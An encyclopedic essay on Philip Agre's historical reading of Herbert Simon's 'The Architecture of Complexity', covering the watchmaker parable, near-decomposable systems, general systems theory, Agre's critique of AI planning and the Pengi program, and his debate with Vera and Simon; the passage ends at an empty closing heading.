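# Philip Agre's "Hierarchy and History in Simon's 'Architecture of Complexity'"

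## Simon's argument that complex systems are hierarchies

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon argued that complex systems of nearly every kind, from molecules to governments, tend to be hierarchies. Philip Agre, a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had trained in artificial intelligence at MIT, examined this argument in "Hierarchy and History in Simon's 'Architecture of Complexity'" (*Journal of the Learning Sciences*, 2003). According to the economist Foss's *Simon on Hierarchy* (2006), Agre read it as a product of its time and as a critique of general systems theory, the mid-twentieth-century attempt to find laws common to physical, biological and social systems. Readers need to know Simon's article first, because parts of it are mathematics that would hold in any decade, and a historical reading has to treat those parts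 differently from the rest.

Simon (1916–2001) began by studying public administration and went on to economics, psychology and computer science. He won the Turing Award and the Nobel prize in economics. With Allen Newell, his colleague at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, he wrote some of the earliest AI programs, including one that proved theorems in logic.

Simon's article began as a talk to the American Philosophical Society, whose members came from every branch of learning, and he warned them that he would discuss fields in which he was "perhaps not even literate." Simon (1996) reprinted it as the final chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, after a new chapter on other views of complexity. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, credits the article with clarifying four ideas: complexity, hierarchy, near-decomposability (strong interaction within subsystems and weak interaction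 between them), and modularity (the division of a system into parts that people can understand, build or change largely on their own).

### What Simon means by hierarchy

Simon defines a complex system roughly as one with many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way." Even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction, it is hard to infer how the whole behaves. A hierarchy is a system made up of interrelated subsystems, each of which is itself a hierarchy, down to some lowest level of elementary subsystem. Which subsystems count as elementary depends on the researcher. An astronomer may treat a whole star as elementary, while one biologist may stop at the cell and another at the protein molecule.

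Simon gives examples from social, biological, physical and symbolic systems. Families group into villages or tribes, and these into larger societies. Cells form tissues, tissues form organs, and organs form systems such as the digestive system. Elementary particles make up atoms, which make up molecules. A book divides into chapters, sections, paragraphs, sentences and words. An observer can usually see the subsystems in biology and physics because they are in different places. To find them in a society, the observer has to chart who talks to whom and look for clusters of dense contact. Simon reconciles the two methods by defining hierarchy in terms of intensity of interaction, which goes with closeness in space in most physical systems.

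Simon's definition of hierarchy is very wide. It covers a diamond, which is a "flat" hierarchy with an indefinitely large number of carbon atoms directly under the crystal, and even nylon, a simple chain of identical units, as a limiting case. So the claim that complex systems are hierarchies rules out little. Simon's stronger claims are about why such systems should be common and how they behave, and he mostly has in mind hierarchies with a moderate number of subsystems at each level.

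Simon also separates hierarchy from authority. He grants that the word "hierarchy" has usually meant a chain of command, in which every unit has a boss who answers to the boss of the larger unit. He calls that special case "formal hierarchy" and says that his own term also covers systems with "no relation of subordination among subsystems," such as molecules. Even in a company, he adds, the chain of command exists only on paper, since employees deal with one another in many other ways. Joe Mahoney, commenting on Foss's post, concluded that Simon's article leaves open whether markets or authority will coordinate the subsystems.

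### The two watchmakers

Simon uses a parable to explain why hierarchies should be common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them both. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he puts an unfinished watch down to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone interrupts him, he loses only the assembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

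Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 each time either man adds a part. Simon estimates Hora's advantage by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, 10 larger and 1 final) where Tempus completes one, which gives a factor of 1/111 against Hora.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average and costs Hora about 5, a factor of 20.
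- Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without a call only 44 times in a million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora gets through ten parts about nine times in ten (0.99¹⁰). Tempus therefore needs some 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly.

The product is about 3,600, which Simon rounds to 4,000.

An exact calculation gives a smaller number. The one that follows is this text's own and does not appear in Simon's article. Count every attempt to add a part as one step, whether or not the phone rings, and let p be the chance that it does. Write E(k) for the average number of steps from an empty bench to an assembly of k parts. The watchmaker must first reach k − 1 parts and then take one more step, and with probability p that step sends him back to the empty bench. So

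E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + p·E(k), which gives E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1)/(1 − p).

Starting from E(0) = 0 and applying the rule n times produces a geometric series, whose sum is

E(n) = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p.

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to assemble his 1,000 parts. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly of ten, or about 1,170 for all 111 assemblies. Tempus needs close to 2,000 times as many steps as Hora, half of Simon's figure.

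The difference comes entirely from the estimate for Hora. Simon's method assumes that every attempt takes as many steps as an interrupted one. This is accurate for Tempus, because practically all of his attempts are interrupted. But nine out of ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten steps, while Simon's method counts only five. Simon's shortcut therefore makes Hora look about twice as fast as he is.

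A factor of two doesn't change the parable's point, but the rate of interruption matters much more. If the phone rings once in 1,000 steps, the same formula gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, a modest advantage for Hora. If it never rings, Tempus is faster, with 1,000 steps against 1,110, because Hora has the extra work of joining his subassemblies. Stable subassemblies save work when disturbances are frequent relative to the size of the thing being built.

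### From watches to evolution and problem solving

Simon applies the parable to biology by imagining parts that drift into a small volume at a steady rate. Before each new part arrives, the collection has a fixed chance of dispersing unless it has already reached a stable form. He says that the assumptions are unrealistic and the numbers shouldn't be taken seriously, though he thinks they understate the advantage of hierarchy. He concludes that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends critically on the number and spacing of the available stable intermediate forms. An earlier estimate by H. Jacobson, which left out such forms, had made the evolution of life look extremely improbable.

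Simon reasons that if every level joins about s subassemblies into one, each level takes about the same time. The total time then grows with the number of levels, which is proportional to the logarithm of the number of parts. This holds if subassemblies form at the same time, as molecules can. Hora works alone and builds them one after another, so his time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts.

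No designer is necessary, because parts come together at random and the survival of stable combinations gives the process all the direction it needs. Simon uses this argument to explain why hierarchies are so common in nature. Other complex forms could exist, but they would take too long to evolve. This explanation assumes that complexity in our world had to evolve from simplicity, a premise Simon states in his conclusion. He also applies the argument to politics, suggesting that Alexander the Great could build his empire quickly where large stable states already existed, and that after his death it broke into some of the major pieces that had composed it. Simon calls this idea a fancy and leaves it to historians to judge.

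Simon sees the same pattern in human thought. He describes looking for the proof of a theorem as searching a maze, in which a person tries transformations of what is already known, dropping some paths and following others. A partial result that the searcher can recognize as progress has the same role as a stable intermediate form in evolution, because it preserves what has been achieved so far. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Someone who tries combinations blindly will, on average, have to test half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one, which takes an average of 10 × 50, or 500, trials.

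From this Simon draws the broad conclusion that human problem solving, at every level of insight, "involves nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity." The selectivity comes from feedback from the environment or from memory of similar problems. The example also shows how much his argument depends on the environment, because the clicks are a property of the lock. A burglar facing a safe that doesn't click has no partial results to save, however clever he is. Simon thought the safe might exaggerate the savings, because it treats all arrangements as equally likely, and he regarded the watchmakers as an "exceedingly conservative" guide.

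### Nearly decomposable systems

After explaining how hierarchies arise, Simon describes how they behave, using a building as his main example. Its outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

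To put this in mathematical form, Simon sets out a matrix whose entries are the rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of difference. His illustration has three rooms. These are his figures for two of them, room A with three cubicles and room B with two, with a zero where cubicles share no wall:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
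| A2 | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 | 0 | 100 | – | 0 | 2 |
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | – |

All the large entries fall inside square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. A matrix is nearly decomposable if we can order its rows and columns so that every entry outside such blocks is below some small bound, ε. In any system with such a matrix, each subsystem behaves in the short run approximately as if the others were not there. In the long run, its behavior depends on the others only in an aggregate way. In the building, one thermometer per room is enough after the first few hours.

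Simon does not check this himself, but his figures are simple enough to do so by hand. If we leave out the third room and assume that every cubicle has the same heat capacity, temperature differences inside a room fade at rates of about 100 or more. Let a and b be the average temperatures of the two remaining rooms. The links between the rooms add up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, so once each room has evened out, a changes at the rate 6(b − a)/3 and b at the rate 6(a − b)/2. Both rates depend only on the room averages, not on the temperature of any single cubicle. The gap between a and b therefore closes at a rate of 5, about twenty times more slowly than the gaps inside the rooms.

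The general results and the building example both come from work on economic models. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, represented a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems, one for each block, overlaid with an aggregate system that has one variable for each block. This separates short-run from long-run dynamics and justifies economists' common practice of studying one part of an economy while ignoring its weak links to the rest.

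Hartfiel's *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (1996) later gave a qualitative proof for matrices whose entries are probabilities of moving from one state to another. When such a matrix is multiplied by itself repeatedly, the rows within each diagonal block become practically identical after fairly few steps, so the starting point within the block no longer matters. All the rows of the matrix match only much later, and by then the starting block no longer matters either.

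The theorem does not establish which real systems have such a matrix. Simon concedes that near-decomposability is a strong property and that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems have it, but he maintains that such systems are far from rare in nature. His best evidence is chemical. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule together have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, against about 10 for hydrogen bonds, so ignoring every bond weaker than a covalent one divides matter into its molecules. For organizations, his evidence is that most people deal regularly with only a few others, and he compares the boundaries of departments to the walls of the rooms. The economy fits except for consumers, who have strong links to almost every industry. The social cases are less secure than the chemical one because Simon gives no measured values for departments.

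### Easier to describe, and easier to notice

Near-decomposability also makes a system easier to understand. Simon observes that a person drawing a face will usually sketch the outline first, then add the eyes, nose and mouth, and then the pupils and lashes. A description built up this way leaves out relations between the details of different parts, but little is lost if the system is nearly decomposable. For example, someone studying the relations between two nations does not need to track how each citizen of one deals with each citizen of the other.

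Simon adds that hierarchies tend to be repetitive, and that repetition allows short descriptions. For example, all proteins are made from different arrangements of twenty amino acids. He also describes a square array of 64 letters, built from a few recurring blocks, with only 35 symbols by giving each block a name. He proposes an "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so a tolerable description of reality can leave out nearly all possible interactions.

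A description can give either a state or a process. A circle can be described as the set of points at an equal distance from a center, which is a state, or by the instruction to swing a compass around, which is a process. For Simon, solving a problem means getting from a state description to a process description. The solver compares the situation he wants with the one he has and looks for actions that will remove the difference. Simon calls this means-end analysis and sums it up as finding the recipe for a given blueprint. He extends the idea to heredity, treating genes as instructions for building an organism, much like a computer program.

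Simon acknowledges that if hierarchy makes complex systems intelligible, people may fail to notice the ones that lack it. Complex systems that are not hierarchic, he writes, "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding," because analyzing them would take more memory and computation than we have. He does not settle whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss the rest of it. The evolutionary argument persuades him that the first is "at least half the truth," and he allows that it may not be the whole truth. This concession weakens his long list of examples as evidence, since people could list only the systems they had managed to understand. His claim about the world therefore rests mainly on the watchmaker parable, whose lesson he thought clear even though he distrusted its numbers.

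## Agre's reading of Simon in the setting of 1962

The following account of Agre's essay is second-hand, based on a blog post in which Foss summarized the essay in one paragraph and quoted one fragment. According to Foss, Agre claimed that Simon was criticizing general systems theory for trying to "elevate self-organization over any hierarchical principles." Self-organization is the rise of order from interactions among parts, with no part directing the whole. Foss also credits Agre with the claim that Simon's argument reflected the general outlook of his time. Foss does not report what Agre said about modularity in AI, what he would have replaced Simon's account with, or why he addressed the essay to researchers on learning.

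### General systems theory

Ludwig von Bertalanffy, an Austrian-born biologist, proposed general systems theory because he kept finding the same patterns in sciences that had little contact with one another. For example, one equation for growth that speeds up and then levels off can describe both an animal population and a chemical reaction sped up by its own product. In the mid-1950s, Bertalanffy founded what became the Society for General Systems Research with the economist Kenneth Boulding, the physiologist Ralph Gerard and the mathematician Anatol Rapoport. Levin notes that interest in the theory was starting to accelerate just as Simon wrote.

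Simon opens his article with the proposals for a general systems theory, and in his first footnote he names Bertalanffy, Boulding, Gerard and the psychologist J. G. Miller as its prominent exponents. He writes that one might well feel that such diverse systems "could hardly be expected to have any nontrivial properties in common." In the footnote he also refers readers to a more skeptical paper that he and Newell published in 1956.

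But Simon describes that earlier paper as "perhaps too skeptical in the light of the present discussion," and he begins the next paragraph by allowing that the search for common properties may not be entirely vain. He praises cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, as a fruitful point of view. Then he offers hierarchy as a property that very different systems share. He claims only that his theories may have "relevance" to other fields, and says that "application" would be too strong a word. Still, he was attempting what the systems theorists wanted to do, so if the article is a critique of general systems theory, Simon had also partly come to accept the theory he was criticizing.

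The part of Foss's summary about self-organization is harder to confirm. Simon does not mention self-organization in his opening paragraphs or in the footnote. His account of evolution, which needs no designer, describes a case of self-organization, and Levin describes the article's subject as "the evolution and self-organization of complex systems." So Simon can't have meant hierarchy, in his sense of the word, as the alternative to self-organization. He could consistently have objected to theories of self-organization that left out stable intermediate forms. Self-organization does conflict with authority, but Simon distinguished authority from hierarchy.

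The contrast may partly reflect Foss's own interests. He begins his post by complaining that Simon tended to "elevate hierarchy and organization over markets," and economists often treat the market as the standard example of order that nobody directs. Foss uses the same verb, "elevate," to describe how the systems theorists treated self-organization. The wording is Foss's, though Agre may have drawn the contrast in those terms too.

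Some systems theorists did pay attention to levels. Boulding ranked systems on a scale of increasing complexity, and Pondy, an organization theorist, explains that Boulding meant the scale to be cumulative, so that each level has all the properties of the levels below it. At the sixth level, for instance, a system organizes information into an image of its surroundings but does not know that it knows. Pondy's example is a pigeon in a Skinner box, the cage in which psychologists train animals with rewards. Self-consciousness appears at the seventh level. Boulding was ranking kinds of system, whereas Simon was describing systems nested inside one another. Even so, Boulding was a leader of the movement, and he gave levels too much importance to have been putting self-organization above "any" hierarchical principle. Langlois (1983) calls systems theory "multifarious" and describes how a tightly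 knit mathematical specialty had separated from the looser body of ideas. Anyone describing what systems theorists believed should therefore name the theorists they mean.

Simon's disagreement with the systems thinkers is easier to document on the subject of wholes. He accepts that a complex whole is more than the sum of its parts, but only in the "pragmatic sense" that inferring its behavior from the parts is hard. In a footnote he separates this view sharply from that of the physicist Walter Elsasser, who had argued that living things follow laws that physics alone cannot supply. Simon returned to the subject in the chapter he added to *The Sciences of the Artificial* in 1996, where he divided twentieth-century work on complexity into three phases:

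- theories of biological emergence, after the First World War
- cybernetics and systems theory, after the Second
- contemporary complexity theory, from the 1960s on

*Simon on complexity*, a commentary on that chapter, describes him as skeptical, in both 1962 and 1996, of the irreducible holism associated with the first two phases. It also places Simon's approach to society in the second phase, because he held on to hierarchy and near-decomposability. If that is right, Simon belonged to the movement he was criticizing and disagreed with it mainly about whether one can explain a whole by its parts.

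### Government and business in 1962

Foss quotes Agre only once, on the second claim: "the patterns that Simon discerned became visible within the larger context of the time." Foss suggests the name "McNamaraism" for that context and adds that Alfred Chandler's *Strategy and Structure* also came out in 1962. Both remarks are outside the quotation, so neither can count as Agre's.

The name refers to Robert McNamara, who used statistics to manage bomber operations for the Army Air Forces during the Second World War. After the war he joined Ford with colleagues known as the Whiz Kids, became the company's president in 1960, and left within weeks to become Secretary of Defense. At the Pentagon his staff sorted spending by purpose across the army, navy and air force, and compared the cost and expected effect of the alternatives. Peter Klein, in a comment on Foss's post, adds two business trends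 of the 1960s. One was the conglomerate, a company that owns many unrelated businesses. The other was the "management by the numbers" of Harold Geneen, who ran ITT, one of the largest conglomerates.

Chandler, a business historian, studied how du Pont, General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Sears had reorganized into divisions from the 1920s on. Each division had its own managers and ran a product line or a region, while a head office decided where to invest and judged the results. Joe Mahoney points out in another comment that the economist Oliver Williamson connected Chandler's work with Simon's in 1975, long before Foss mentioned them together.

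A firm of this kind roughly fits Simon's description of a nearly decomposable system. Suppose a company makes cars in one division and refrigerators in another. If a shipment of car doors arrives late, the car plant stops the same day and the refrigerator plant carries on. If cars sell badly for several years, head office has less money to invest, and the refrigerator division eventually gets less of it. The firm's total funds link the divisions in the long run, much as average temperatures link the rooms in Simon's building. Simon spent his career studying organizations like this, so he would have had a good example of the pattern to draw on.

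Simon supplies some evidence for this himself. He signed the article as Professor of Administration and thanked the Ford Foundation for a grant for research on organizations. He tells his audience that he will report on "particular kinds of complex systems encountered in the behavioral sciences," and that his theories might apply elsewhere because they are formulated so abstractly. Agre, as Foss reports it, goes further and traces Simon's ideas to the period in which he worked as well as to the systems he studied.

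The year 1962 itself matters less than Foss's examples suggest. When Simon gave his talk that April, Chandler's book was only just appearing, and McNamara had been at the Pentagon for about fifteen months. Simon's thinking about organizations was much older. *Simon and the Sirens* (Daston, 2015) traces Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people decide with limited knowledge and limited powers of calculation, to *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a revision of his doctoral dissertation. JC Spender, a third commenter on Foss's post, thinks Simon took the idea of an organization as coordinated subsystems from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management in the 1930s. If institutions did help Simon see hierarchies, the large companies and public agencies of the 1930s and 1940s probably influenced him at least as much as McNamara's Pentagon.

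"McNamaraism" is also an awkward name for what Simon described. McNamara used analysis to strengthen his office's control over the armed services, which concerns authority rather than hierarchy in Simon's sense. Spender asks whether Foss and the other commenters read Simon's "hierarchy" as something close to traditional bureaucracy, and Simon's definition supports his suspicion. Chandler's divisional firms are the better comparison because their divisions are only weakly linked, though their head offices also have plenty of authority.

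Many of Simon's examples, such as the division of books into chapters, were common knowledge long before there were large corporations. He calls the hierarchical structure of living things "a familiar fact" and the division of music into movements, themes and phrases "well known." The institutions of the mid-twentieth century could at most explain why Simon grouped cells, books and companies together, and why his readers found this natural.

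The history of design offers independent support for that weaker claim. Carroll writes in *Dimensions of Participation in Simon's Design* (2006), first presented in 2002, before Agre's essay came out, that hierarchy had a major role in the new design methods of the 1960s. His examples include structured programming, which builds programs out of nested blocks, the "waterfall" model, which develops software in a fixed series of stages, and systematic instruction, which breaks a skill into component skills and teaches them in order. Systematic instruction is an obvious concern for readers of a journal on learning, although nothing in Foss's summary indicates that Agre discussed it.

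According to Carroll, the limits of this approach became more evident from the 1970s on. The software engineer Fred Brooks showed that the requirements of a complex system emerge while people are building it, so the first division into parts is nearly always wrong. The architect Christopher Alexander and his colleagues found that many useful design ideas come from concrete patterns of use, which designers miss when they work downward from the whole. If enthusiasm for dividing problems into parts rose in the 1960s and weakened later, that fits Agre's view that Simon was expressing the outlook of a period. It is weaker evidence about what influenced Simon, because the works Carroll cites for structured programming and the waterfall model date from 1968 and 1970, after Simon's paper. The people who wrote them may have learned from Simon or shared his habits of thought.

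The fragment that Foss quotes is fairly mild. When Agre writes that Simon "discerned" patterns which "became visible", he allows that the patterns were there to be seen. Simon himself explained what people fail to notice by the limits of human memory and computation, which would apply in any century. Agre's sentence implies that what people can see also depends on when they live, which is compatible with Simon's explanation.

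Agre had already looked at his own career in this way. In a 1997 chapter about his years in AI, he described his story as one "of the historical conditions of a path," and he worried that readers might think he was condemning AI researchers "as conspirators or fools." The same year, he published a chapter on how people use arithmetic in everyday life, in a book on situated cognition, the study of thinking in the settings where people do it. By 2003, judging from his list of publications, he was writing mostly about institutions, the internet and democracy. An essay on Simon's historical setting for a journal about learning was therefore close to work he had been doing for years.

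## Agre's earlier critique of planning and his exchange with Simon

Fifteen years before he published his essay on Simon, Agre attacked AI's theory of planning, which also gave hierarchy a central place. In AI, planning means working out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal and then carrying it out. When Agre was a graduate student at MIT in the 1980s, most AI researchers assumed that people act this way and that robots should too. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), Agre argued that people mostly improvise.

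### How a planner makes breakfast

Agre traces the planning view to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They rejected an extreme form of behaviorism that explained behavior as a series of isolated responses to isolated stimuli. They defined a plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism that can control the order" of a sequence of operations, and they thought it was essentially the same as a computer program. They took the idea of dividing goals into subgoals from the General Problem Solver (GPS), an early program by Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon. So in 1988 Agre had already placed Simon near the start of the planning tradition.

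In the 1970s, AI researchers modeled plans on the way programmers write software, in which a procedure calls smaller procedures until it reaches ones that do the actual work. Agre shows how such a planner would divide up making breakfast:

- assemble the materials: get out the utensils, cereal, milk and orange juice
- combine them: make the cereal and pour the juice
- eat: repeatedly take a spoonful or a drink
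- clean up: take the utensils to the sink and wash them
- put everything away

The step of making the cereal divides further into opening the box, pouring the cereal, opening the milk and pouring the milk. The lowest level consists of "primitive" actions, such as picking up an object. A separate part of the program, the executive, then carries out the primitive actions in order. The finished plan is a hierarchy in Simon's sense, a symbolic one, like a book divided into chapters and sections.

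### What Agre thought was wrong with it

Agre first objects that planning takes too much work in a world that changes. Researchers usually tested planners in simulated worlds where nothing moved unless the program moved it. In a shared kitchen, for example, other people might leave the can opener behind the breadbox. Agre grants that planning ahead avoids some trouble, but the planner has to choose actions before it has information about the circumstances in which they will be carried out. The executive only carries out the plan's steps, so when something goes wrong it has to return control to the planner. The planner must then reconstruct what it was doing, assess the damage, such as spilled milk, and make a new plan nearly identical to the old one. In a busy environment, it might have to do this every few seconds.

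David Chapman, a fellow student who worked closely with Agre, gave an example of how much a planner may have to consider. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) describes Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks. One problem had 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and a program that records where every block is has to distinguish among them all. Blockhead looked only for the next letter it needed and moved any blocks on top of it to the table, without recording what they were. Its decision-making part was a circuit of 152 logic gates. Chapman called the program trivial. Its simulated vision read the blocks' positions directly from the computer's memory, so the example supports his point about how much a full model of the world has to track, but doesn't address the difficulty of seeing.

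Agre also thought that planning misrepresents ordinary life, which he considered almost entirely routine. He spent a couple of years writing down episodes from his own day, such as washing dishes. In one, he is making tea in a friend's kitchen. He gets out a cup and a tea bag, puts the kettle on and has to wait. After a few rounds he realizes that he could get out the cup while the water heats, and the next time he puts the kettle on first. He improved the routine by repeating it, without simulating the steps in advance. Agre concludes from such cases that most trouble is harmless and that people deal with it as it comes. His evidence consists largely of his own anecdotes about low-risk activities, so it is weak evidence about surgery or air traffic control. He treats the plans people do make as one resource among many for deciding what to do.

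Agre called his alternative a running argument. An agent continually decides what to do now, rather than following a finished plan, and records the reasons for each decision. When something in the world changes, the agent reconsiders only the decisions that depended on it. This takes little computation as long as little changes from one moment to the next.

A stronger argument in the thesis, which does not depend on anecdotes, compares two agents that know the same ways of dividing goals into subgoals. One plans all of breakfast before moving. The other chooses only its first subgoal, then the first part of that subgoal, and so on until it reaches something it can do at once. It decides what comes next only after it has acted. If nothing unexpected happens, both agents perform the same actions in the same order. An observer would see the same hierarchical pattern in each, though only the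 first has a stored hierarchical plan. Researchers therefore can't infer from orderly behavior that a stored plan produced it. But the second agent still needs to know how goals divide into subgoals, so the argument shows only that the stored plan is unnecessary, not that hierarchy is.

Agre wanted to keep the first kind of hierarchy and add a second, made up of cycles within cycles. For example, a household buys milk every couple of days and salt every couple of months, and each day's chores belong to many such cycles. He thought researchers should keep both kinds in mind, because each draws attention to things the other leaves out. He also observed, as Simon had, that a company's organizational chart only approximates how its members deal with one another.

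Agre's third objection, made in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (Agre, 1997), is that "planning" has two meanings in AI. As a technical term it refers to particular algorithms, but as a description of people it covers any behavior with some order or purpose. A researcher who builds a planning program in the narrow sense can therefore seem to have explained planning in the broad sense, and someone who denies that people run such programs seems to deny that any coherent process lies behind people's behavior. Agre believes that "knowledge" and "model" have the same double meaning. He says that researchers did not intend to deceive anyone with these words, and that the vagueness helped them apply a technique from one subject to another.

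In *Computation and Human Experience*, a book he also published in 1997, Agre warned that researchers who don't recognize the metaphor underlying their work will treat every failure as a technical difficulty and miss the deeper mistake (quoted in Joho the Blog's *Agre on minds and hands*). His remedy was "critical technical practice", in which researchers do technical work while also examining their assumptions and the history of those assumptions. They build a system, ask what its failures reveal about the ideas behind it, revise those ideas and build again. Agre wanted critics of AI to keep building things because he thought outside criticism could not replace the experience of trying to make something work.

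### Pengi

Chapman wrote the best-known program to come out of this work, Pengi, and Agre joined him in the later stages. Agre and Chapman (1987) presented it as a program that could engage in "complex, apparently planful activity without requiring explicit models of the world." Pengi played a version of the video game Pengo, in which the player controls a penguin in a maze of ice cubes. Bees chase the penguin and kill it if they get close enough to sting. Both the penguin and the bees can kick ice cubes, and a sliding cube kills any creature it hits.

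Pengi had a simulated visual system and a central system that chose the moves. It could see the whole board, but it picked out what mattered by placing a few markers on the image. For example, it could move a marker along a row until the marker met an object, or check whether two objects were in line. The central system consisted entirely of logic gates and kept no record of earlier moments. Pengi's only memory, a small one, came from the markers, which is why Chapman objected when people called it a merely reactive program.

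A conventional program would have given each object a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and recorded its location. Pengi represented objects by their role in what it was doing, such as "the bee I am attacking" or "the ice cube I am kicking." Agre called this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here," whose reference depends on the speaker's situation. If Pengi switched to another bee, the same rules applied at once, because the new bee was now the one it was attacking.

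Pengi's best trick shows how this worked. When no ice cube was in line with a bee, Pengi could kick one cube so that it slid into line with the bee and stopped against another cube. It would then move the penguin behind the first cube and kick it again. A planner would make the second kick because it was the next step in its plan, whereas Pengi made it because it detected a cube, a bee and a clear path between them. It would have done the same if the cube had arrived there by chance. If the bee flew off or a better target appeared, Pengi did something else. But Agre and Chapman had foreseen the trick and designed the circuit to perform it, so they had done in advance some of the thinking that a planner would have to do during the game.

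Pengi also drew on Simon's work. Agre describes its method as a version of means-end analysis, Simon's name for the technique GPS used. GPS applied the technique in an internal simulation, while Pengi applied it by acting in the game. Agre and Chapman also compared their player to the ant in Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial*, whose winding path reflects the obstacles on the ground more than any complexity in the ant.

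Agre reported that Pengi played a little better than he did and sometimes won. This showed that a program could pursue goals in a fast, unpredictable game without constructing a plan, but not that people work this way or that the method would extend to tasks where important things are out of sight. Chapman thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice and could not recognize certain kinds of new situation. Agre acknowledged that a video game, in which opponents try to kill the player, is a poor model of everyday life.

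Agre later became more critical of Pengi. It had an overhead view of the board and no body, so almost anything on the screen might matter at any moment. It could keep track of a particular bee only by following it across the screen, much as older programs kept track of objects by name. Agre concluded that Pengi had reproduced some of the confusions it was supposed to avoid and was not "the clear-cut alternative that we had hoped."

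### The argument with Vera and Simon

By the early 1990s, people were grouping Agre and Chapman with several other critics of AI under the label "situated action", the view that continuing interaction with the surroundings mainly organizes behavior. Simon and Alonso Vera, his colleague at Carnegie Mellon, replied to the whole group in *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993), published in the journal *Cognitive Science*. They thanked Agre for comments on earlier drafts. They concluded that situated action was no alternative to the established theory, because the programs built to illustrate it were themselves symbol systems.

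For Vera and Simon, a symbol is a pattern that stands for something and that a system can compare with other patterns to decide what to do. Symbols need not be words, and the person or machine using them need not be aware of them. By this definition, "the bee that is chasing me" is a symbol, even though it refers to different bees at different times. If a symbol always had to refer to the same thing, they point out, words such as "this" and "she" would not be symbols either.

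Vera and Simon support the point with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One way to solve it is to keep a list of goals in memory. They describe another way that relies on looking. The player finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it if possible. If other disks block the move, the player tries to move the largest of those first. This method needs no stored list of goals, and the player can resume after any interruption by looking at the pegs. It has everything that was supposed to be special about Pengi, and Simon had described it in 1979.

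Vera and Simon also reject the picture of planning that their opponents attacked. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had written that canoeists abandon their plans once they are in the rapids. Vera and Simon answer that a good plan keeps canoeists away from the worst places and includes ways of getting back on course. They see most plans as strategies for choosing each action based on current information. They add that Pengo is not a very complex task, because the player controls only one figure and can see everything. Their harder example is Navlab, a self-driving vehicle. One version followed roads using a neural network, which could not determine when to turn left to reach a destination, so the vehicle also needed a map and a plan. Chapman had predicted in 1989 that hybrids of this kind would combine the worst features of both approaches, and Navlab's success is evidence against that prediction.

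Agre replied in the same journal with "The Symbolic Worldview". His thesis and his 1997 chapter, though not written as replies to Vera and Simon, also answer the charge that Pengi was nothing new. Agre argues that the field's vocabulary is so elastic that researchers can describe almost any new program in the old terms, so their ability to do so does not settle whether the program contains a new idea. Vera and Simon's broad definition of a plan illustrates the problem. If a plan can be any strategy that selects actions according to the current situation, then Pengi's rules are a plan, and Agre's claim that Pengi played without one is false by definition.

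Clancey's *Situated Action*, a response with the same main title in the same issue, makes a similar complaint about "symbol system." He says that the term, used so broadly, covers vending machines, cats and people, and asks what it then explains. Vera and Simon do use it broadly, counting the information in DNA as symbolic. A definition this broad can't help an engineer choose between naming every bee and tracking only the one under attack, the choice that interested Agre.

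Vera and Simon are right that Pengi used symbols in their sense, which refutes any claim that situated action does without symbols or representations. This is a weaker objection to Agre, who presented deictic representation as a theory of representation. The two sides still disagree about how much of intelligent behavior depends on planning, and each has some evidence. Vera and Simon report that beginners often solve the Tower of Hanoi by looking and tend to plan more as they gain skill, which counts against associating skill with improvisation. But Agre had accepted that detailed planning makes sense where the world is predictable, as it is in the Tower of Hanoi, where disks stay where the player puts them.

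Near the end of their article, Vera and Simon explain when a system like Pengi can survive. Its surroundings must divide into "semi-independent components" and be "sufficiently empty" that it can safely ignore most of them. These conditions closely resemble near-decomposability and the empty world hypothesis in "The Architecture of Complexity," though Vera and Simon do not cite that paper here. If they are right, Agre's improviser depends on the kind of world that Simon described in 1962. For example, a cook can deal with spilled milk as it happens because the spill has little effect on the rest of the kitchen.

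### From Pengi to the essay on Simon

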